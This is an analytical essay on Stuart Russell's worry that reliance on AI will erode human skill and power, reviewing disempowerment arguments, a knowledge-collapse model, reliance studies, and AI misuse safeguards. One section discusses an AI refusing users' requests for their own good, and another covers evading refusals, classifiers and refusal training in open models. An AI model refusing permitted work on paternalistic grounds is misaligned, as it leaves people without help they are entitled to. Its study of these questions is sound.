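
### A trillion person-years of learning

Russell's argument begins with the fact that nobody is born knowing about medicine or sewers, so civilisation survives only because each generation learns to run it. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he estimated that this learning has taken about a trillion person-years, since just over 100 billion people have ever lived and each spent about ten years learning what their civilisation needed.

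The estimate is very rough, since many of those people died in infancy. Most of that time also went on teaching children what their parents already knew, including skills hardly anybody needs now, such as making stone tools, so the total doesn't measure a store of knowledge that people could lose all at once. The rate of learning matters more than the total. If eight billion people live for 70 years on average and spend ten of those years learning, humanity needs more than a billion person-years of learning every year just to keep the knowledge it has.

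The next step is that people do all this learning largely because they have to. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Russell said that grades, honours and Nobel prizes exist mainly because societies needed competent people. Once that need disappears, he thinks the customs that reward learning might decay very quickly. He noted that children who grow up in the wild, without other people, don't write poetry or try to learn physics. That example shows that scientific curiosity depends on culture, but not that a culture of learning depends on practical need.

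People still spend years learning to play chess well, even though the game has no practical use and a computer beat the world champion in 1997. This suggests that some learning would probably survive without any need for it. But enthusiasts learn what they enjoy. Russell's examples of people who keep civilisation going include sanitation workers as well as doctors and engineers, and few people would study sewage treatment for pleasure.

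Capable AI could remove the need to learn in a way that earlier technology did not. Books store knowledge, but someone has to read a book about sewers before they can use it to clear a blockage. An AI system that understands sewers and controls the pumps could clear the blockage even if no person knew how.

Russell's last step is that lost knowledge is hard to recover. Suppose everyone in a profession works for 40 years, their start dates are spread evenly, and then people stop joining.

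| Years since the last person joined | Share of practitioners still working | Years until the last one retires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 40 |
| 10 | 75% | 30 |
| 20 | 50% | 20 |
| 30 | 25% | 10 |
| 40 | 0% | 0 |

After 20 years, half of the practitioners, who were also the teachers, have gone. If a beginner needs ten years beside an expert, the profession has to start recruiting again by year 30, because after that no expert will work long enough to finish training anyone. But there may be no sign of trouble then, because the machines are doing the work well. Russell compares the process to slowly boiling a frog.

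Companies might stop recruiting without meaning to end a profession. Ide's *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) describes an economy in which beginners work for experts in exchange for training. Much of what they learn is tacit, meaning the expert can't fully put it into words and beginners have to pick it up by working alongside her. If AI lets the expert do more alone, she needs fewer beginners. Her firm saves money now, but fewer people learn her skills, so there are fewer experts a generation later.

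Russell often uses two stories to describe where this might lead. In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live in separate rooms, where a machine meets all their needs and they spend their time giving and listening to lectures. They forget how the machine works, and when it breaks down they die. In the film *WALL-E* (2008), people on a spaceship have become fat and helpless because robots look after them. Both stories illustrate the claim but are not evidence for it, and they differ on the last step, since the people in *WALL-E* recover.

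### Why a safe machine might not prevent it

A machine built to Russell's design ought to predict the problem and sometimes refuse to help, because it is meant to serve people's preferences and most people want to stay capable. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Russell compared this to parents who stop tying their child's shoelaces. He told Lex Fridman that such a machine wouldn't fly people up Everest by helicopter, because they have to climb the mountain to get the benefit.

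Russell fears that people will override these refusals because they are "short sighted and lazy". They could also buy a different machine. Suppose one company sells an assistant that makes students draft their own essays before it comments, and another sells one that writes the essay. A student with a deadline tonight will probably choose the second. The first company can win him back by making its assistant slightly less strict, and its competitor can respond in the same way. This competition may produce students who can't write, which neither company wants.

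Deference is the main safety feature of Russell's design, but it makes overuse harder to prevent. The robot in the off-switch game defers because the human may know better. If she overrules its refusal to tie her shoelaces, the robot has to judge whether she has revealed something new about what she wants or is just feeling lazy. A robot that always gives in doesn't prevent overuse, but one that insists it knows better is harder to correct when it is wrong, which is the problem the design was supposed to solve.

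Preferences also change. In the *Daedalus* essay, Russell lists as an open problem whether a machine should serve a person as she is in 2022 or as she will be in 2035. He doesn't connect this with overuse, but it could undermine his hope that machines will stand back. People who grow up relying on machines may not mind being dependent on them. A machine that serves their preferences would then have no reason to stand back, even if earlier generations would have been horrified by that dependence.

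In *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, a 2020 interview on the Mindscape podcast, Russell says that a machine that had learned its owner's preferences well enough could stop asking permission. It would become an obliging servant like Jeeves, the butler in P. G. Wodehouse's novels, who knows what Bertie Wooster wants before Bertie does. But Bertie can hardly get out of any difficulty without Jeeves, so the pair also illustrate overuse well.

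### When institutions stop needing people

In Russell's account, people lose power because they lose abilities. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose power even if they kept all their abilities, because nobody would need those abilities.

Kulveit and colleagues start with two reasons why institutions serve people. People can vote, go on strike or take their money elsewhere, and institutions can't function without them. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. Kulveit and colleagues argue, following the historian Charles Tilly, that this dependence helped make states more responsive. A government that needed skilled workers and a motivated army had a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

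Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than elections do, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it. If AI did nearly all the work, a state could live on taxes from AI companies and would have less reason to care what its citizens thought. People would lose influence over the economy too. Pay for work makes up about 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. If wages disappeared and nothing replaced them, companies would have little reason to make what ordinary people want.

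Managers who would rather keep people involved could still end up replacing them, because a company that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. Voters might try to protect human jobs by law, but the companies that profit from replacing people could spend some of their profits on influencing politics and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In the milder one, people grow richer, perhaps through investments or a universal basic income, while their influence over the economy shrinks. This could look like success for decades. In the more severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is very rich.

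Pensioners are a possible counterexample. They do little paid work, but many governments treat them generously, partly because they vote. This suggests that institutions can go on serving people whose work they don't need. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably reply that elections matter only because human officials and soldiers accept the results. Probably the most important question about their argument is whether elections would still matter in a state that needed no human staff. We can't answer it from history, because every state so far has needed people.

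The argument also assumes that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, finds that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while institutions still needed people for a few essential jobs, those people would keep some bargaining power.

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a mechanism that makes Russell's worry more urgent. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "anticipatory disinvestment" for people having less reason to train for a job once they expect a machine to take it, even if the machine can't do it yet. Suppose that students stop entering radiology in 2030 because they expect software to replace them by 2035, but good enough software doesn't arrive until 2045. If careers last 40 years, as in the earlier table, more than a third of radiologists would have retired by then. The resulting shortage would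 make hospitals even keener to buy the software.

### A model of knowledge collapse

Russell blames laziness and short-sightedness, but knowledge could also disappear in a society of sensible people. The working paper *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, presents a mathematical model of how this might happen.

In the model, a good decision requires two kinds of knowledge. An investor needs general knowledge, such as how shares and bonds work, and knowledge of her own situation, such as when she will need the money. Studying gives her both, and it adds a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares, as when a programmer fixes a fault in her own system and explains the solution online. Each person's contribution is so small that she ignores it when she decides how hard to study.

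AI then arrives and gives people accurate advice about their own situations. In the basic version of the model, it adds nothing to general knowledge. Because people have less need to study, they contribute less to the shared stock, which also goes out of date as the world changes. If *X* is the stock of general knowledge, measured by how precisely people know the relevant facts, the stock *X*′ that the next generation inherits is given by

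1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + λ*E*) + Σ²

Here *E* is everyone's total effort, λ is how much shared knowledge each unit of effort produces, and Σ² is how much the world changes between generations. If effort falls to zero, the stock of shared knowledge shrinks every generation.

In the simplest version, a decision succeeds only if a person gets both the general facts and her own situation right. The chance of success is then the probability of getting the facts right multiplied by the probability of getting her situation right. The percentages below are invented for illustration.

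| | Chance of getting the general facts right | Chance of getting one's own situation right | Chance of a good decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 90% | 70% | 63% |
| Soon after AI arrives | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| Several generations later | 60% | 95% | 57% |
| After a complete collapse | 0% | 95% | 0% |

The people in the second row act reasonably, since they make better decisions than their parents did, with less effort. Their descendants make worse decisions because, in this model, even good advice about one's own situation is useless without general knowledge to combine it with.

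Acemoglu and colleagues find that general knowledge can collapse completely only if people cut back sharply on learning when the reward for it falls. In their model, effort *e* lowers a person's utility by *e*^α/α, and knowledge that has nearly vanished will keep shrinking only if α is below 1.25. A 10 per cent fall in the reward for an extra hour of study would then have to reduce effort by more than a third. If people respond less strongly, more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge but doesn't eliminate it.

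If people respond that strongly, a society can end up with either a lot of general knowledge or none, depending on how much it starts with. As AI becomes more accurate, a society must start with more knowledge to avoid losing it all, and beyond a certain accuracy it loses all of it regardless of where it starts. People are therefore generally best off in the long run with AI of intermediate accuracy. Better ways of sharing what people have learned always help.

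Nobody knows whether people respond this strongly. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, points out that the whole argument depends on this number, which hasn't been measured. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that programmers have become less active on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow because they ask AI instead. This is a good example of people adding less to a public store of knowledge, but it doesn't show that the knowledge itself is disappearing.

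The model also leaves out factors that might help knowledge survive. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations don't overlap and that its people all have the same preferences. A real society has older people who can teach the young, and some people who would study whether or not it brought them any reward.

The basic model's most important limitation for Russell's argument is that its AI produces no general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues also tried a version in which AI does, and general knowledge still falls but doesn't vanish. Superhuman AI would presumably produce a great deal. People might then keep getting excellent decisions from machines while understanding less and less about them. The basic model therefore describes the AI of the next few years better than the AI Russell has in mind. Still, it supports one step of his argument by showing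 why even hard-working, sensible people might learn too little when most of the benefit of their learning goes to others.

### Haven't people always depended on others?

People already rely on specialists and machines for nearly everything. Almost nobody who owns a refrigerator could build one, and being unable to grow wheat doesn't enfeeble a city-dweller.

Russell replies that until now some human has always had the knowledge. City-dwellers can't farm, but farmers can, and they train other farmers. Farmers also need things from people in cities, so each side has some power over the other. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people would have no such power over machines that did all the work, or over whoever owned them.

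The objection does show that Russell's worry is about societies more than individuals. Civilisation needs only enough people who understand power stations to train the next group, and everyone else can safely delegate. Nobody knows how many people would be enough, and the number is probably different for surgery and sewage treatment. But if the number is small, a society could hand over most of its work to AI without becoming enfeebled.

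### Weren't people wrong about writing and calculators?

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites the long record of alarms about new inventions as a reason to doubt the knowledge-collapse model. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who fears that writing will make people forgetful. More than two thousand years later, some parents and teachers worried that pocket calculators would ruin children's arithmetic, but neither invention made people stupid.

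This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain of disaster, but the old fears were partly right. Few people today can recite a long poem from memory, and many adults would struggle with long division. People still gained more than they lost. They also took precautions, such as teaching children to add before giving them calculators, which may be why some of the fears proved exaggerated.

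Kulveit and colleagues add that a calculator does the arithmetic but leaves a person to decide which sum to do and what the answer means. AI can increasingly do that part too. Socrates complained that a written text can't answer questions, but that meant readers still had to think for themselves. An AI system can answer questions and act on its own answers. Writing and calculators took over part of a job, so we can learn less from their history about a machine that could take over all of it.

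### Would a life without necessary work be so bad?

Some philosophers think people should welcome the end of necessary work. John Danaher argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that work is bad for many people and that they could live well without it, partly through games and virtual worlds. Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a world where technology has solved every practical problem, and suggests that people could still find value in pleasure, play, and goals they set for themselves.

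Russell agrees with some of this. In his Mindscape interview, he described a possible "golden era" in which AI gives everyone on Earth the living standard of well-off people in the West, and nobody has to fight over the necessities of life. He objects only to "idle enfeeblement", in which people stop learning and stop trying to do anything of value.

The best reply to Danaher and Bostrom is that not having to work is different from being unable to. A surgeon who retires to play chess can go back to work if she gets bored or the hospital needs her, but her enfeebled great-granddaughter can't take up surgery even if she wants to. Even if a life of games is a good one, people may want to be able to leave it, and they will want some say over the machines that keep it going.

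But this reply doesn't defend everything Russell says. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he called a future in which humanity has lost its purpose a disaster, alongside nuclear war and ruinous climate change. That is a judgement about what makes life worth living, and someone who thinks friendship and play give life enough purpose can reject it and still worry about losing control of AI.

### Couldn't the machines teach people again?

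A serious objection to the last step of Russell's argument is that if machines know everything people have forgotten, they could presumably teach it. Russell himself told CNN that general-purpose AI could provide much better education. A safe machine would teach medicine to anybody who asked, even after the last human doctor had retired. Russell's description of the loss as "almost irreversible" is too strong, as long as the machines work and people want to learn.

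The machines may not always work, and people would need their old skills most in an emergency like the one in Forster's story, where the machine has broken down. A broken machine couldn't teach people those skills again, and training a new generation of engineers takes years that people might not have.

People may not want to learn either. Anyone can already read a medical textbook, but most people don't, because they have no plans to become doctors. In the CNN interview, Russell asked how teachers could motivate students to write essays when ChatGPT can write one in two seconds. A patient and entertaining AI tutor would help, and might persuade far more people to learn for pleasure. It would help less with subjects that people find dull, or that take ten years of hard work before they become useful.

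Relearning a skill also doesn't restore the power that went with it. A machine could train a thousand excellent doctors, but if hospitals no longer need human doctors, the new doctors will have little influence over how hospitals treat patients.

People who have come to rely too much on AI might recover by learning from it, but they may not think to ask. In *WALL-E*, the captain can learn all about Earth and farming from the ship's computer, but he only starts asking after a robot brings a living plant on board.

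## What studies show about reliance and lost skill

If Russell is right about overuse, people should learn less when a machine can do the work for them. Experiments on schoolchildren and programmers mostly support this. The evidence that people lose skills they already have is weaker, and studies of doctors have had conflicting results.

### Pupils practising mathematics

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, describe a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. A control group practised maths problems with their textbooks and notes. A second group had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which drew on advice from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. All three groups then took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives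 the results relative to the control group:

| Group | Practice problems solved | Score on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutoring chatbot | 127% more | About the same |

If a pupil in the control group scored 60 on the test, a similar pupil who had practised with the ordinary chatbot would have scored about 50. But a teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought the chatbot was helping. Bastani and colleagues think pupils used it as a "crutch" and then struggled without it.

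The tutoring chatbot avoided most of this harm, so the way a company designs its software makes a difference. But the result is also a little disappointing, because the pupils who used it did no better on the test than the control group, even though they had solved more than twice as many practice problems.

The trial was large and randomised, but it covered only one subject at one school. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that it consisted of four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, on about 15 per cent of the semester's material. We don't know whether the pupils who fell behind caught up later. These pupils failed to learn new material, so the trial isn't evidence about whether people lose skills they already have.

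### Programmers learning an unfamiliar tool

Adults can have the same problem. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, paid 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a collection of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Everyone had instructions and web search, and a randomly chosen half also had a chatbot that could write the complete solution. All of them had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

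The programmers with the chatbot scored an average of 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz than those without it, a gap of about three quarters of a standard deviation. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17 per cent difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15 per cent. If you picked one person from each group at random, the one without the chatbot would have the higher score roughly 70 per cent of the time. With only 26 people in each group, the true effect could be between a quarter of this size and nearly twice as large.

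The chatbot didn't make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. But it did help people finish, as everyone with it completed both tasks, while four of the 26 programmers without it ran out of time on the second.

Shen and Tamkin think people learned more without the chatbot because they made mistakes and had to fix them. The median programmer ran into three errors without the chatbot and one with it. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill people need to supervise a machine that writes code.

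Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of people using the chatbot and sorted most of them into six groups:

| How people used the chatbot | Number of people | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
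| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or repair their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

People who used the chatbot to understand the code did much better than those who used it to avoid that work. This plausibly explains the overall result, but the groups were tiny. People also chose how to use the chatbot, so the better programmers may have been the ones who asked better questions.

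The experiment's main weakness is that it lasted about an hour. The participants earned a flat fee, were told to work as fast as they could, and had no reason to think they would need Trio again. Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the research, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years. The two groups took about the same time and the quiz covered only one unfamiliar tool, so the paper doesn't prove that AI makes its users slower or dumber, though Goedecke complained in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that people were treating it as proof of both.

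The chatbot was also an old one, based on GPT-4o. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when an AI agent does the whole job, because they have less need to think about it. That seems likely, but their experiment didn't test it.

In two studies, people gained from AI without learning much. Wu and colleagues found that people wrote better emails and performance reviews with AI, but that the improvement disappeared when they worked alone on later tasks. Wiles and colleagues found a similar pattern among consultants without technical training who used AI for data science, and compared the AI to an "exoskeleton". Neither result means that AI made people worse at the work than they were before.

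*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a preprint from MIT, is more famous than any of these experiments but provides weaker evidence. Kosmyna and colleagues asked 54 people to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help, and recorded their brains' electrical activity. The ChatGPT users showed weaker connections between brain regions and had more trouble quoting from the essays they had just written. Only 18 people took part in the final session, in which some of the ChatGPT users had to write without it.

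Stankovic and colleagues published a comment criticising the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in the reported results. A simpler problem is that a person's brain presumably does less work when a machine is writing the essay, whether or not the person has lost any skill. To show that people had become worse writers, researchers would need to compare essays they wrote alone before and after a long period of using ChatGPT.

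### Doctors who get used to AI

The best evidence on established skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Some doctors use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. A standard measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

A 2025 paper by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced this kind of AI. The paper, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. If AI caused this, the doctors were missing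 adenomas in about six more of every 100 patients they examined without it.

But the study wasn't randomised, so different patients, the time of year or some other change at the clinics might explain part of the fall. Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which doctors found a polyp, or growth, of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

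| Doctors | Detection without AI, before | Detection without AI, later | Timing of the later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced, Poland | 28.4% | 22.4% | While they used AI on other patients |
| 6 experienced, Norway | 28.3% | 27.2% | After they had stopped using AI |
| 7 less experienced, Norway | 31.9% | 36.3% | After they had stopped using AI |

Neither change in Norway was statistically significant. The less experienced doctors detected more while they had the AI (39.5 per cent), but Pedersen and colleagues found that most of this benefit disappeared after the AI was removed, once they adjusted for differences between patients.

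The timing may explain why the two studies disagree. The Polish doctors were still using AI on some patients, so they may have become less watchful when it was off. If so, their skill may come back when they stop using AI altogether, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest. Hospitals that kept using AI would still have a problem whenever they had to manage without it.

Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the AI, so they were unlikely to lose skill by using it. Their detection rate didn't improve when they used it, and some found its sound signal disturbing.

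The Norwegian result also does not rule out some harm. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Three of the less experienced doctors did no more than 25 examinations each after the AI was gone. They were also still learning, so improvement from ordinary practice over nearly two years might have hidden a loss of skill.

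Two other studies are more encouraging. According to Pedersen and colleagues, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for about three years after AI was introduced and found that detection without it didn't decline. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas even improved faster. Here too, the experience doctors gained in that time could have made up for any harm. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better on measures of quality than those who had trained without it. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily have affected the result.

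Together, these studies give reason to worry about doctors who switch between working with AI and without it, but they don't establish that AI makes doctors worse at finding growths.

### Pilots after decades of automation

Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer than doctors. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much of the flying they did themselves. The pilots could still read the instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, but they had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires. For example, *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that they had become less proficient at tracking the aircraft's position without a map display.

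Research from the 1970s found much the same in pilots who took a break from flying. They kept their manual flying skills, but within a few months they were worse at calculations, procedures and knowing where they were.

This is a bad combination for anyone who supervises a machine. When the automation fails, the pilot has to work out what is happening before his manual flying can help. Casner and colleagues concluded that keeping the mental skills this takes may depend on how actively pilots follow what the automation is doing. A pilot who lets his mind wander gets little practice from watching the automation fly.

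The study included only 16 pilots and didn't compare them with their younger selves, so it can't show how much skill each had lost. Unlike most workers, pilots are also retested regularly by their employers. This may be why their basic flying skills survived automation, and we can't assume that an office worker's skills would.

### Conversations with Claude

People can also overuse AI by letting it make their decisions, which tests of skill don't measure. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They checked whether the chatbot might give users false beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or lead them to act against their own values. Most of their figures measure the potential for harm, because researchers can't usually see what a user does after a conversation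 ends.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048 per cent, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. For instance, some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once, with complaints such as "it wasn't me".

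Conversations with a severe risk of false beliefs are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 of them. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one of the three problems, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development.

Some of this is malfunction rather than overuse. For example, a chatbot that tells a frightened man he is right about a government plot has given him a false answer. Overuse is closer to what happens when users repeatedly ask a chatbot for the exact words to send to a partner. The chatbot does as they ask each time, but they may stop deciding for themselves what they want to say.

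Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave a thumbs-up to risky conversations more often than to others. This fits Russell's fear that people will choose machines that do too much for them. Users who had clearly acted against their values were less pleased, presumably because they had noticed the result. But those who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, so a company that relied on ratings would struggle to detect the problem.

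Among conversations that users rated, the share with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't explain the rise. People may have come to trust Claude with more personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

The figures could be too high or too low. Another AI model graded the conversations, and more than 95 per cent of its grades were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. If it wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up most of the 0.076 per cent. But many people who regret following a chatbot's advice will never tell it. The researchers also looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether anybody became less able to make decisions over time.

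### Twice as much code to check

Software companies are a good place to see what happens to human checking when AI produces more work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer wanted to double their output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews.

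Ten months later, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. AI probably didn't cause all of this increase. He and colleagues prefer an estimate of 46 per cent, which allows for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Two other methods gave smaller effects of starting to use AI, and neither was statistically significant at the usual level.

The number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the amount of code:

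| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests had also roughly tripled, so these percentages understate the change. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards, and the number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. People were writing more review comments in total, but they couldn't keep up.

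Code quality didn't fall suddenly. Developers didn't undo a larger share of their changes, and AI-written code wasn't followed by an unusual number of repairs. Much of the missing human review may therefore have been unnecessary, or the automated reviewers may have done it well enough. But these measures would miss faults that take a long time to appear.

He and colleagues studied only one company, which had unlimited access to AI tools and managers who were keen on them, and they didn't test anyone's skill. Still, reviewing is one way for programmers to learn how their colleagues' code works. If they do less of it, they may end up responsible for software that none of them understands, even if each can program as well as ever.

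Open-source projects show a less consistent pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI's help were closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in AI research and development projects, people typically reviewed AI-assisted changes about 8 percentage points less often than other changes. The gap disappeared after adjusting for how much each contributor had submitted, which suggests that a few prolific contributors were responsible for it.

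When people do review AI-written code, they may take more trouble over it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review than human-written code. More rounds could mean that reviewers were careful or that the code needed more work, but either way, not everyone approves whatever the AI produces.

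### From individuals to generations

Apart from the pilots, these studies followed people for a few years at most, and often for only an hour. Claims about enfeeblement concern whole societies over generations, and enfeeblement could happen even if nobody in these studies lost any skill.

Suppose that doctors who trained before AI can find 95 of every 100 growths without help, and keep that ability until they retire, while doctors who train with AI learn to find only 80 without it. If careers last 40 years and doctors retire at a steady rate, the average falls to 87.5 after 20 years and to 80 after 40. A study of experienced doctors would find no deskilling at any point, because no individual doctor would get worse. The average would fall only because doctors trained with AI replaced those who retired.

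A study that filled this gap would therefore have to follow a profession as well as the people in it. Researchers could give a random sample of radiologists the same test every year, without AI, and compare the scores of newly qualified radiologists with those that newly qualified radiologists got ten or twenty years earlier. They would also need to count how many people still join the profession and how many are good enough to teach it. These records could also help to measure how much less people study when studying brings them less reward, which the knowledge-collapse model depends on.

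Skill is only part of enfeeblement, so the study would also have to measure power and dependence. For power, researchers could record how often radiologists overrule the software, how often they are right to do so, and whether the hospital follows their decision. For dependence, they could measure how long a department takes to return to its normal standard of care without AI. Russell's worry would look much more serious if this took a day in 2030 and a month in 2040, but he would probably be wrong about radiology if it still took a day.

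The hardest part of a long-term study would be finding people who don't use AI to compare with those who do. Hospitals or countries that adopt AI late could serve as a control group for a while, but perhaps not for twenty years. It can be hard to keep people from using AI even for an hour. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35 per cent of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

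## Safeguards against malicious users, modifiers and builders

Keeping powerful AI away from criminals is harder than keeping paid volunteers off a chatbot for an hour, which some researchers have failed to do. Governments and AI companies can try many safeguards, but few work against malicious users, modifiers and builders alike.

### Limits on a company's own customers

When OpenAI prepared to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it used most of the measures that companies have against malicious users. *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous abilities. A model reaches that level if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack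 on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

Refusal training builds a safeguard into the model itself. Developers reward the model for declining harmful requests and answering harmless ones. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI chose the requests, and real attackers will think of others.

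OpenAI also runs classifiers, which are separate systems that check for signs of misuse and can block an answer. Some of them read the model's internal activity as well as its words. OpenAI monitors accounts for patterns that no single conversation would reveal. It tracks high-risk customers across several conversations, and Astra refuses a wider range of requests from them.

Monitoring matters because an attacker can keep trying. Suppose, for illustration, that classifiers catch nine in ten of the harmful requests that Astra fails to refuse. Then 0.85 per cent of attempts succeed. If attempts are independent, somebody who makes 100 has a 57 per cent chance of at least one success. If the company closes his account after ten, his chance is only 8 per cent. Closing the account does little good if he can come back under another name, so companies also check the identities of customers who want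 the most dangerous functions.

Under restricted release, a company gives certain functions only to people it has vetted. OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full hacking abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the group included the American government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI wouldn't name the organisations. It planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for people who defend computer systems.

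What a customer can do depends heavily on their level of access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported tests of an earlier generation of models on requests for advanced security work. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to selected defenders, responded to 95 per cent of the requests. The ordinary model responded to 1.5 per cent and the version in Daybreak Blue responded to 2 per cent, so most vetted defenders got hardly more help than the public.

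Defenders need this help because finding a flaw to fix it is much the same work as finding it to exploit it. OpenAI admits that Astra's safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. In November 2026 it released a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a limited number of customers who test systems by attacking them, with stricter identity checks and closer monitoring. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reported that some security researchers complained that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open-weight models without safeguards. They have a point, and it gets stronger as open-weight models catch up. Restricting a new ability mostly hinders attackers until they can get it elsewhere, after which the restriction mostly hinders defenders.

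None of these measures restrains people who run their own systems. The developer can't monitor them, and Russell (2023) told the US Senate in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* that refusal training is "trivially easy" to remove from open models. The measures wouldn't restrain a malicious developer either. OpenAI, for example, wrote the Preparedness Framework and decides whether its own safeguards are good enough, so relying on the framework requires trusting OpenAI.

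### Keeping the parameters from modifiers

A malicious modifier can't do anything until he has a copy of the model's parameters, so the obvious defence is to keep them secret. A company can store them on only a few computers, limit which employees can access them and watch for unusual transfers of data. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, listed 38 ways someone might steal the parameters and defined five levels of security, from one that should stop amateurs to one that should stop most operations by the world's most capable spy agencies. Nevo and colleagues thought that no company could yet reach the highest level and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

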